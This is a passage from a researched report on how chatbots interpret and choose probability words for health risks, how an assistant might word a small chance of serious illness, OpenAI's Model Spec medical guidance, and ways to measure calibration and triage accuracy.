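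Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute the difference to politeness. People often say "possibly" to soften bad news they are sure of, and 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful put the chance of deafness at 74%, while those who thought the doctor was unsure put it at 55%. The effect disappeared among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions.

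This explanation could have the causation backwards. Someone who already assumed that the doctor meant a high probability might conclude that the doctor said "possibly" to be kind. The study also left out 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news, and its scale started at 10%, so nobody could answer 2%.

The health studies don't show a simple severity effect either. On average, readers put the chance of a "rare" event at 10% if it was severe and 14% if it was mild. For "common" events, the figures were 43% and 50%. Each average comes from only three studies. Readers may assume that severe side effects are less frequent, and they have little reason to think that the wording of a medicine leaflet is meant to spare their feelings. The severity effect is more plausible when someone says "you may have this", which is closer to what a chatbot says to a worried person. None of these studies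 tested whether people think a chatbot softens its wording out of tact.

### "Common" and "rare" on medicine leaflets

In 1998, the European Commission tried to give fixed meanings to the words that describe how often side effects occur. "Common" covers risks from 1% up to 10%, and "rare" covers risks from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000. People read "rare" as about 10% on average, which is 100 times the top of the official range.

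*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a leaflet with either the official word or the number. Those who read the word gave estimates 35 percentage points higher for "common" side effects and 10 points higher for "rare" ones, and they were less willing to take the medicine. Many people who read the number also overestimated the risk. Depending on the trial, between 9% and 50% of those given the number stated the risk correctly.

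Real patients also overestimate the risk of side effects when it is described in words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes a study of 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. They estimated the chance of a "common" side effect at 34.2% when they saw the word and 8.1% when they saw the number. For a "rare" side effect, the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

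The results differ when people have to choose a word for a number. In *Risk communication in clinical trials* (2010), 45% of participants described a risk of 1 in 200 (0.5%) as "common", and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official label. Other people read "common" as more than half, but these participants had five labels to spread over risks from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20,000, and many probably used the labels to rank the risks. The meaning of a word therefore depends partly on which other words are available, which also matters when researchers make a model choose from a list.

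### How models read the words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 probability expressions a number from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51%, compared with 37% in the figures from Mosteller and Youtz.

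Petridis and colleagues warn that this gap could falsely reassure patients. If a model uses "unlikely" for a complication with a 25% chance and the patient takes the word to mean 18%, the patient will be less worried than the model's estimate justifies. They also suspected that the gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but the difference was only about 2 points and the evidence for it is weak.

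Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's, and sometimes made them worse. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had started estimating how often anyone would type the text of the question.

The human figures in this comparison date from 1990 or earlier, and the choice of benchmark matters. Against the 43% from the health studies, the gap for "possible" shrinks from 14 points to 8. The gap also reversed when the questions were medical. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, wrote questions as patients might ask them and had four chatbots interpret ten terms. These are the averages for calm questions about mild conditions, when the chatbots had to give a number:

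| Word | Official meaning for side effects | People | Four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 12% |
| Unlikely | none | 18% | 19% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 30% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36% |
| Likely | none | 72% | 69% |
| Very likely | none | 84% | 82% |

Here, the chatbots gave "possible" a lower probability than people do, with averages from 14% for Grok 2.0 to 56% for Gemini 2.0. The reversal may be due to the medical setting or to the use of older models. For the side-effect words, the chatbots' averages fell between the official meanings and people's readings. A patient who asks what "rare" means on a leaflet could therefore get an answer of 4%, which is closer to the official meaning than the patient's own guess but still at least 40 times too high.

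Most of the time, however, the patient would get no number. When Jackson and colleagues let the chatbots answer freely, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 30.9%. The odds of a reply having no number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe and 4.63 times as high when the question sounded anxious. Claude gave no number in 42.8% of its replies to anxious questions. The people most likely to overestimate a vague word were thus the least likely to get a number. Anxious wording also made replies 69% longer. Most patients in the health studies preferred to have numbers, alone or with words, though someone who is frightened may well want a longer and gentler answer.

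### When the model has its own opinion

A model may also have to interpret somebody else's probability words, for example when a patient pastes in a scan report and asks what "possible malignancy" means. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found that a model's own beliefs can interfere with how it interprets such words. They used sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. On statements like this one, which nobody can check, 7 of the 10 models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did on average.

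The researchers then switched to general-knowledge statements, half of them false. Maria's belief about the capital of Peru doesn't depend on what the capital is, and people's answers hardly changed when a statement was false. But across the six best models, the average reading was 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, with a difference of 49.5 points for "possible".

These models are old now, and it isn't always harmful for background knowledge to affect how a model conveys probability. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines about two imaginary research teams that both considered their findings "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but only that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. Many people would welcome the caution in the vaccine headline. Making the same kind of adjustment to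 a scan report is worse, because the radiologist has seen the scan and the model hasn't. A model that treats cancer as implausible in a 30-year-old could make the radiologist sound less concerned than they did in the report.

### From a number to a word

A chatbot that tells someone about a risk has to choose probability words as well as interpret them. Petridis and colleagues tested both by giving each model a number, asking for a word that described it, and then asking the model in a new conversation what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 came within 4.5 points of the original number on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 within 6.6. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse than that.

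The researchers drew their numbers evenly from 0 to 100, so few of the numbers can have been as low as 1%, where an error of 4.5 points would matter most. A model can also use probability words consistently but differently from its readers.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied which words models choose to describe probabilities. They gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, presented as the output of a forecasting program, in six settings: cancer, anaphylaxis from a drug, floods, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, which depended on how tightly the 100 estimates clustered.

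The consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated runs on the same input that produced the same phrase. A model that always answered "likely" would get a perfect 1, so the researchers added a calibration score. For every pair of cases that received different phrases, it checks whether the case with the stronger phrase also had the higher probability. A correct pair counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a reversed pair as 0. The researchers then multiplied the average by a penalty for leaving phrases unused.

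Suppose a model calls a 5% risk "very unlikely", a 25% risk "likely" and a 45% risk "unlikely". Two of the three pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.67. The model used three of the seven phrases, so the penalty is log 3 / log 7, or 0.56, and the final score is 0.38.

Suppose another model calls the same three risks "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain". It ranks them correctly, so it scores 0.56, even though it exaggerates all three. The score depends only on the order and variety of the phrases, so despite its name it mostly measures discrimination.

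| Model | Likelihood: calibration score | Likelihood: consistency | Certainty of forecast: calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 moved up the list of phrases step by step as the probability rose, and the setting made almost no difference. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' phrases with the ranges that experts assign to them, which is a better test of calibration in the ordinary sense. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, with almost no tendency to choose phrases that were too strong or too weak. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to choose phrases that were too strong. Such phrases would alarm readers, whereas the word-reading test by Petridis and colleagues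 suggested that models would reassure them too much. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so it isn't clear that chatbots as a group err in either direction.

No model did well at describing how certain the forecast was. Nearly all of them defaulted to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". But the test was rather unfair, because it penalised models for not using "completely uncertain", which was never a good description. Even in the most scattered sets, nearly all the estimates lay within about 14 points of the centre. When the researchers scored the answers against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

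Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test to see whether the models had struggled because they had to work out the statistics from 100 raw numbers. This time, the researchers supplied the most likely value and a measure of how concentrated the estimates were. No model's scores improved, and some of the smaller ones did slightly worse, though their scores varied less from one setting to another. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in turning numbers into words. If a hospital pairs a good risk calculator with a chatbot, the chatbot could therefore still describe an accurate figure wrongly, at least if it runs on a small model.

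The lowest probability in the test was 5%, so even GPT-5.4's excellent result doesn't show which words the model would use for a risk of 0.5% or 2%.

Chatbots also use these words to express how sure they are of an answer. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated the probability each phrase corresponded to by checking how often GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when it used that phrase. The best fit for "very likely" was 36%, while people read it as 85%. These results come from exam answers and an old model. Still, when a chatbot says "this is very likely a tension headache", the reader can't tell whether it is describing how common tension headaches are or how confident it is in its reasoning.

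### "It is possible that this is a tumour"

Suppose a chatbot correctly estimates that someone with headaches has a 2% chance of a brain tumour and writes, "It is possible that this is a tumour." The sentence is true, but it would be equally true if the chance were 0.01% or 90%.

One reader might take "possible" to mean only that a tumour can't be ruled out, which is close to the truth. Another might take it to mean about a 50% chance. The average interpretation in health studies is 43%, more than 20 times the risk the chatbot was describing. A reader with that interpretation would expect 43 of 100 people with the same symptoms to have a tumour, when only two do.

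The reader may then wonder whether the chatbot is breaking the news gently. In the French study, people who thought "possibly" was tactful rated the probability of deafness 19 percentage points higher than people who thought it expressed doubt. If the same gap applied here, a reader who would otherwise estimate 43% would estimate above 60%.

Whether this misreading changes what the person does depends on how high the probability must be to justify acting. If the threshold is 1%, both 2% and 43% justify seeing a doctor, and the misreading mainly causes unnecessary worry. But 2% is below NICE's 3% threshold for an urgent cancer referral, so a family doctor who agrees with the chatbot's estimate might reasonably decide against one. A patient who believes the chance is 43% will then probably feel dismissed.

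A more careful word helps only a little. "Unlikely" would lower the average reader's estimate to 18%, and by Mosteller and Youtz's rule, "very unlikely" would mean about 9%, still more than four times the actual 2%. A model asked to put 2% into words would probably choose something like "very unlikely". In an ordinary reply, though, it may just be listing what it can't exclude, and none of these tests examined how it chooses words in that case.

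The word "possible" can also mislead the next model. If the patient later asks a chatbot to summarise the conversation for a doctor, and the conversation never mentioned the 2%, the chatbot has only the word "possible" as an indication of the risk. The models tested by Petridis and colleagues interpreted that word as about 51%.

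## How should an assistant tell someone about a small chance of serious illness?

A patient who reads "It is possible that this is a tumour" may imagine a 43% chance when the chatbot's estimate was 2%. Giving the number would correct that misreading, but people misread numbers too. Even a patient who understands the number may not know whether to go to hospital tonight.

The Making Numbers Meaningful project has reviewed experiments on how patients and other laypeople respond to health numbers. Two of its papers deal with single probabilities, such as the chance of having a disease. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers how likely an event seems to people, how much it worries them and what they intend to do. *Part 1*, by the same team, covers whether people can find a number in a text, remember it and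 calculate with it. The project's literature searches ended in 2020, before people were asking chatbots about their symptoms in large numbers.

The team graded its evidence as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient based on how credible and consistent the findings were, so strong evidence can support a small effect. A format that makes a risk seem smaller is an improvement only if people were overestimating the risk, which they tend to do when a small risk is described in words.

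### Words or numbers?

Strong evidence shows that people respond differently to words and numbers. In 12 highly credible findings, people generally thought a side effect more likely, or worried about it more, when they read the European Commission's official word for its frequency than when they read the matching number. In eight of ten findings, words also had more influence than numbers on people's intentions, such as whether to take a medicine. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as strong in their paper, but their abstract leaves words out of its short list of formats shown to affect intentions or behaviour.

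Other words can make a risk seem either larger or smaller. In one experiment, a risk seemed smaller when described in words than when given as a percentage with a count. In another, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. If that also happens with symptoms, people with a trivial risk will worry too much and people with a serious one too little, which is bad for triage.

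A chatbot could also give both a word and a number, as in "very unlikely, about 2 in 1,000". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people on topics other than health. Numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone, and people distinguished low probabilities from high ones more clearly. The health review has three findings on this combination, and they are inconsistent. In one, adding a word to a number made the risk seem larger but no more worrying. That is a reason to choose the word carefully, but a reader who has the number can at least see what the word was supposed to mean.

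### Which number?

The same small risk can seem larger or smaller depending on how a chatbot writes it. This table applies the grades from Ancker and colleagues to an illustrative risk of 2 in 1,000:

| Choice of wording | How likely the illness seems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in 500" instead of "2 in 1,000" | More likely, and more worrying | Strong |
| "0.2%" instead of "2 in 1,000" | About the same | Strong |
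| "2 in 1,000 are ill" instead of "998 in 1,000 are not" | More likely | Moderate |
| Adding a story about a patient who was ill | More likely | Moderate |
| Adding the chance of another event, such as a car accident | About the same | Moderate |
| Adding extra decimal places | More likely | Weak |
| Adding the average person's risk | Unclear | Conflicting |

The "1 in X" format has the most research behind it. Sixteen findings showed that it alarmed people more than other formats did, and six showed no difference. Two of the three findings on intentions also showed a stronger effect. A company could therefore write "1 in 500" if it wanted more of its users to see a doctor, or "2 in 1,000" if it wanted fewer to, and both would be accurate. Using one format for every risk would remove the temptation to choose numbers this way.

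The evidence on percentages is less settled than its grade suggests. *From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 experiment, found that small chances seemed larger when written as percentages than as counts out of 100, and larger still as "1 in X". The confidence intervals were wide, and one experiment doesn't outweigh several earlier findings of no difference. But "2 in 1,000" is a safe choice whichever result is right. It also avoids a decimal point, and a large study cited by Ancker and colleagues found that people remember whole numbers best.

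Researchers often recommend natural frequencies, but they use the term in different ways. Some use it for any count, such as "2 in 1,000". Ancker and colleagues reserve it for a linked set of counts from one group of people, such as 100,000 people who ask, 100 of them who have the condition, and 20 of those 100 who report the symptom. The best-known evidence for natural frequencies is about these linked sets, so it doesn't show that "2 in 1,000" is clearer than "0.2%".

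*The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved Bayesian inference problems correctly when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters got the answer wrong. In a later randomised trial of 329 students, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36.2% of those given natural frequencies correctly worked out what a positive test meant, compared with 21.6% of those given odds and likelihood ratios. The advantage was clear overall but not among the psychology students, who may resemble ordinary patients more than medical students do.

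A chatbot should therefore combine the base rate and the likelihood ratio itself and give a worried person the result. The linked counts can still help someone who asks where the figure came from.

When a reply contains more than one risk, the denominators should match. Suppose a chatbot puts someone's risk at 1 in 500 now and 1 in 20 if they develop a stiff neck (both figures are invented). A hurried reader could see 500, then 20, and think the risk had fallen. "2 in 1,000 now, but 50 in 1,000 with a stiff neck" is harder to misread. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with matching denominators. For a single risk, changing the denominator has no consistent effect on how large the risk seems.

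All this assumes that the chatbot has a good estimate, and it often won't. If the chatbot knows only the upper limit, writing "up to 10 in 1,000" would be more honest, but readers may take the limit as the estimate. One study in the review found that people thought a side effect more likely when they read a band, such as "up to 1 in 100", than when they read a specific figure within it. Giving a range raised perceived risk or worry in some studies and made no difference in others. By contrast, a sentence such as "nobody can predict what will happen to one person" had no effect in three findings, so a chatbot can probably admit that a figure is rough without alarming readers.

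### Comparisons, stories and order

A relative risk, such as "20 times as likely", can be accurate but frightening even when the absolute risk is only 2%. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists standards experts have agreed on for leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment. The experts recommend using the same denominator, time period and scale throughout, and giving both the positive and the negative frame, such as how many people survive and how many die. Related guidance recommends reporting absolute effects.

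The experimental support for some of these recommendations is thin. In most findings on the subject, people thought a bad outcome less likely, or worried about it less, when they also saw the absolute difference that a risk factor or treatment made, but Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as weak. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, which reports two randomised trials, found that neither the format of the numbers nor their framing affected how well biomedical students and consumers understood a summary of medical research. This result may not apply to a single sentence about a single risk, because a long summary has many other things to misunderstand. Another reason to give absolute risks, besides comprehension, is that someone deciding whether to go to hospital needs to compare the risk with a threshold for acting, which is an absolute probability.

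Telling people that their chance of a disease is similar to their chance of a familiar danger, such as a car accident, doesn't seem to change how likely they think the disease is. Stories have a larger effect. If a chatbot mentions a young woman whose "migraine" was a brain haemorrhage, readers will probably think their own risk is higher, although her case doesn't change it.

The order of the information may also matter. In one highly credible experiment, people found a drug's side effects more likely and more worrying when they read about its benefits first. A chatbot that begins with the harmless explanation and ends with the dangerous one might similarly make the danger seem greater. This is a lot to infer from a single study about medicines, and a chatbot's reader might instead miss the danger by stopping before the warning.

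### Reassurance and safety-netting

An accurate number can correct someone's idea of a risk without making them less afraid. In several findings, pictures that showed only the people affected, and not the unaffected people around them, made a risk seem larger than the equivalent count did, but didn't make people more worried. In another study, telling people whose genetic test had come back "screen negative" about their remaining risk, in words or numbers, made no difference to their anxiety. They may already have got most of their reassurance from the label. But some ways of giving a number, such as "1 in X", do affect worry.

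How an assistant describes a small risk matters most for people with health anxiety. Someone who reads that 2 people in 1,000 have a dangerous illness may wonder whether they are one of the two. In a survey of Microsoft employees, most of those who made an appointment with a doctor after searching online were reassured by the visit, but the survey didn't show how long the relief lasted. An anxious person can also ask a chatbot the same question ten times in a night. If it lists a few more diseases each time, it gives them more to worry about. Repeating the same short plan would at least avoid that, provided the symptoms haven't changed.

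Doctors deal with the remaining risk by safety-netting, which means telling patients what to do if certain symptoms appear. An instruction such as "call an ambulance if you can't lift one arm" can work even when reassurance fails, because the patient can follow it without believing that nothing is wrong.

Research on health warnings gives this approach some indirect support. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that messages that use fear are generally effective, and more so when they also help people respond to the danger. Frightening people without giving them a way to respond can lead them to avoid the subject. In an experiment in the Making Numbers Meaningful review, people thought a disease less likely when the text explained how particular actions would reduce the risk. These studies mostly concern prevention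 rather than a symptom someone already has, but they still count against warning that "this could be serious" without saying what to do.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells models to answer medical questions with information but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". They should also include a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help when appropriate, or both.

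In OpenAI's example, which also involves dizziness, a user gets dizzy and can't see when standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. In the approved answer, the model explains that this typically results from a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists common causes and suggests standing up slowly. It then advises seeing a doctor about "sudden, frequent, or severe dizziness". In the rejected answer, the model just announces the diagnosis.

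The approved answer is reasonable for someone who is dizzy only on standing, but as a general pattern its safety-netting is weak. It gives no number, no time limit and no sign that would call for an ambulance, and many people would struggle to decide whether their dizziness was "severe". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec's examples are meant to make a distinction clear, not to simulate a full conversation. This example distinguishes explaining from diagnosing, so it may not show what OpenAI considers the best advice about urgency.

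Elsewhere in the document, however, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" and counts "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding" as a form of lying. A model that hides a small but important risk to keep someone calm would seem to break that rule. A model that describes a brain haemorrhage at length without saying that it is very improbable would arguably break it too.

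The rule against definitive advice is the hardest to reconcile with triage, because both "Go to the emergency department now" and "you can safely wait until morning" are definitive advice. OpenAI's examples about suicide have the model tell people in immediate danger to contact the emergency services, but OpenAI gives no comparable example of telling someone plainly that they don't need urgent care. A model that follows the rule cautiously might therefore be direct about going to hospital and vague about staying at home. That would produce the kind of over-triage that researchers keep finding, though nobody has shown that the rule causes it.

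OpenAI doesn't treat disclaimers as a substitute for help. For a user who asks whether to buy a particular stock, OpenAI rejects an answer that mostly explains that the model isn't a licensed adviser. By the same logic, "I'm not a doctor, please see one" would be a poor answer to a question about a headache. OpenAI also warns models against "unrealistic reassurances", but only in its guidance on mental health.

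These rules are goals that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet. The rule on medical advice is a default, so companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change it. OpenAI has since revised the document. One change, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), added principles for teenagers.

### Do warnings about the chatbot help?

Chatbots already carry general disclaimers such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings would change how 500 American adults felt about using chatbots for health information. They randomly assigned 116 people to see only the usual disclaimer. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk of chatbots, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some people received cards about health-specific risks, and some also read an explanation of how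 language models come to make such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less than those who had not (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale), a small to medium effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust further. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect.

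The warnings didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the warnings and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggests that people who knew more about language models became more confident after the warnings, while those who disliked analytical thinking became less confident. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

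Lower trust is useful only if people trusted chatbots too much to begin with. Those who knew least about language models did trust them most, and the warnings brought their trust closer to everyone else's. But the study didn't test whether anyone became better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison group also skipped the cards, so some of the effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about risks just before answering questions about trust.

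The results suggest that a stronger disclaimer under a reply about a headache would make many people trust the reply less without making them any surer what to do, although none of the cards concerned the chance of being ill and none of the conversations was about an emergency. A caveat that specifies what information is missing, such as "I can't tell from your message whether the pain came on suddenly", gives the person something to act on.

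### Three replies to one headache

Suppose a 34-year-old writes in the evening: "I've had a dull headache since lunchtime. It came on gradually and I've had others like it. Paracetamol helped a bit. I don't have a fever or a stiff neck and I feel normal otherwise. Should I worry?" Assume, for illustration, that 2 in 1,000 people who send this message have something dangerous.

**Escalate whenever danger can't be excluded.** A chatbot can't examine anyone, people leave out important details, and a missed brain haemorrhage may be fatal. This policy also avoids relying on the model's probability estimates, which may be badly wrong. The reply could be:

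> I can't rule out a serious cause. Headaches can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, meningitis or a tumour, and some of these are life-threatening. Please go to your nearest emergency department now.

A written message is never enough to rule out danger, so everyone with a headache would get this reply. Someone with a thunderclap headache would get the same advice as this person and learn nothing from it. The reply also names three frightening diseases without indicating how likely any of them is, since "I can't rule out" is as uninformative as "possible".

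**Lead with the likely explanation.** This reply will be right for nearly everyone who sends the message. It spares them a night in a waiting room and doesn't plant the idea of a brain tumour in an anxious person's head:

> This sounds like a tension headache, which is very common and usually harmless. Drink some water, rest and try to get an early night. If you're concerned, speak to a doctor.

The advice to stay at home is correct for this person. But "usually harmless" could mean 70% or 99.9%, and "if you're concerned" doesn't help someone who asked because they were already concerned. If one arm becomes weak at midnight, the person may remember only that the chatbot said it was tension. The reply could easily include better advice about when to seek help, but it would then be much like the next policy.

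**Give an action, a rough probability and triggers for changing course.** The person learns what to do now, how much danger remains and what would change the advice:

> You don't need to go to hospital tonight. Rest and drink some water. Of 1,000 people with a headache like yours, roughly 998 have nothing dangerous and 2 have something dangerous. Call an ambulance if the pain suddenly becomes severe, or if you get a stiff neck, slurred speech or weakness on one side. If the headache hasn't gone by tomorrow evening, ring your doctor.

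This reply fits the evidence best. It puts the action first, so a person who stops reading after one sentence still has the main advice. It gives the risk as a count, stating how many people would have the illness and how many would not, out of the same total. Each trigger for seeking help is something that the person or somebody nearby could notice. However, it is the longest of the three replies, and it opens with the kind of definitive advice that OpenAI's rule discourages.

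Its greatest weakness is the invented figure of 2 in 1,000. A chatbot that made up this figure in a real reply would be presenting a guess as a statistic. If the model has no good source for the figure, it should say that a dangerous cause is very unlikely and that it can't give a reliable number. The action and the triggers would still be useful without a number.

We can use the threshold formula to compare the policies, again assuming that a needed visit does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm. Suppose that 1,000 people send this message and two of them are ill. If everyone goes to hospital, the two who are ill gain 198 units and the other 998 people lose 998, a net loss of 800. If nobody goes, the total is zero. Now suppose the triggers bring in 20 people who are well and one who is ill, who arrives late enough to halve the benefit. The gain is 49.5 units and the loss is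 20, a net gain of 29.5.

Vague triggers could reverse that result. If "seek care if you feel worse" brought in the same ill person and 60 people who were well, the net loss would be 10.5 units. A long list of symptoms could have the same effect, because almost everyone would have at least one by morning.

The right action also changes with the probability. If 20 in 1,000 such people had something dangerous, sending all of them to hospital would bring a net gain of 1,000 units. The third policy's reply should then begin with "Go to the emergency department now". It could still add that most people with these symptoms turn out to be fine, which might make the journey less frightening.

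Real messages are rarely as complete as this one. If the person had written only "I have a bad headache, should I worry?", the chatbot should first ask whether the pain came on suddenly, rather than start with any of the three replies. It should add in the same message that a sudden, severe headache needs an ambulance, in case the person never writes back.

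## How can calibration be measured?

A reply's probability, urgency level and wording can each be wrong, and each takes different data to check. Researchers check a probability against what happened to many people who received a similar one, and an urgency level against someone's judgment of the right level. To check the wording, they have to ask readers what they believe after reading it. Most published tests check only the urgency level.

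### Stated probabilities

A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with what happened. Researchers group people by the probability of illness the model gave them, such as 0–10% or 10–20%, and plot the share of each group who turned out to be ill against the group's average stated probability. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. Points below the line mean that it overstated the risk.

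Groups wide enough to include risks of both 0.2% and 8% are useless for a headache. Narrower groups need a lot of people. Among 1,000 people whose risk really is 2%, the number of serious illnesses could easily range from 11 to 29 by chance. At a risk of 0.2%, it would take about 50,000 people to observe 100 cases.

Researchers often summarize the diagram with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and observed rates, with larger groups counting for more. A model can do very well on this measure without using any information about the patient. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, and four general-purpose models on 135 stages of CARE-Bench cases. Each model gave the probability that each of four actions was the right one. The models'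 calibration errors ranged from 0.133 to 0.317. A rule that gave every patient the same four probabilities, based on how often each action was right in other cases, had an error of only 0.009. For example, it always gave a non-urgent appointment a 36.5% chance of being right, and the actual share was 35.6%.

The Brier score also rewards discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the person was ill and 0 if not, so lower is better. Suppose 2% of people have an emergency. A model that always gives a probability of 2% scores 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02², or 0.0196. Always giving 0% scores 0.0200, and always giving 10% scores 0.0260.

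The first two scores are nearly identical, even though one model tells everyone that there is no danger. The score squares the error, so being wrong by 2 percentage points adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, while being wrong by 8 points adds 0.0064, 16 times as much. In a test on 200 people, "always 0%" would score better than "always 2%" by chance about one time in eleven.

A logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so a single emergency that the model gave a 0% chance makes its total score infinite. The choice of score changed the result in the test by You and colleagues. Jev beat the rule that ignored the patient on a four-action version of the Brier score (0.610 against 0.730), but lost to it on the logarithmic score (1.371 against 1.347). Both scores compared Jev's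 probabilities with the benchmark's labels, so neither measures how well Jev could estimate the chance of illness.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether acting on the probabilities would do more good than harm:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of people with an emergency whom the model sends to urgent care, FP (false positives) is the number of people without an emergency whom it sends there, and n is the total number of people. The action threshold, t, is the stated probability above which the model sends someone to urgent care. The last factor, t/(1 − t), comes from the threshold formula and converts needless visits into the same unit as needed ones. At a threshold of 1% it is 1/99, so 99 needless visits cancel out one needed visit.

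| Probability stated for everyone | Brier score | Net benefit, 1% threshold | Net benefit, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.0101 | −0.0316 |

At the 1% threshold, the model that always estimates 0% sends nobody for care and has a net benefit of zero. The model that always estimates 2% sends everyone, and its net benefit is equivalent to finding ten emergencies per 1,000 people with no needless visits. The two models therefore differ clearly in net benefit, although their Brier scores are almost the same.

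But net benefit can't distinguish 2% from 10% at that threshold, because both lead to the same decision. It also doesn't measure the extra fear that hearing 10% probably causes. At a threshold of 5%, the exaggeration sends everyone to hospital and does net harm. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which also means they don't have to agree on one.

Calculating net benefit requires outcome data for everyone, including people who stayed at home. A study that followed only people who reached a hospital would omit many of the emergencies that the chatbot missed.

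### Urgency levels

Signed error measures whether a chatbot's recommendations are, on average, too urgent or not urgent enough. Researchers number the urgency levels from 1 to 4 and subtract the reference label from the recommendation, so a positive result means too urgent. In the psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the average was +0.47 levels. Opposite errors cancel out in this average, so it should be reported with the absolute error, which ignores direction. The absolute error was only slightly larger, at about 0.49, because nearly all the incorrect recommendations were too urgent.

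Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model tends to overstate or understate urgency. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined cases from five public datasets and tested 12 models on the 527 cases that had a single clear label. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 78.0%, but Gemini over-triaged 18.2% of cases and under-triaged 2.5%, while GPT-5-mini over-triaged 5.5% and under-triaged 16.5%.

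Ranking measures such as Kendall's tau-b check the order of the cases and ignore where the cut-offs lie. A cut-off model estimates both. In a common version, the probability that a chatbot chooses level k or a lower one is

1 / (1 + e^−(cₖ − a × u))

where u is the urgency of the case, cₖ is the chatbot's cut-off between level k and the next one up, and a is how sharply it distinguishes cases. If a is close to zero, the chatbot gives much the same spread of answers to a cold and a stroke. If a is high but every c is too low, it ranks the cases well and recommends too much care. The relabelling test in the psychiatric study was a simpler way to look for the same fault. Both need plenty of cases at every level, since a handful of emergencies can't show where the emergency cut-off is.

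### From test cases to the people who ask

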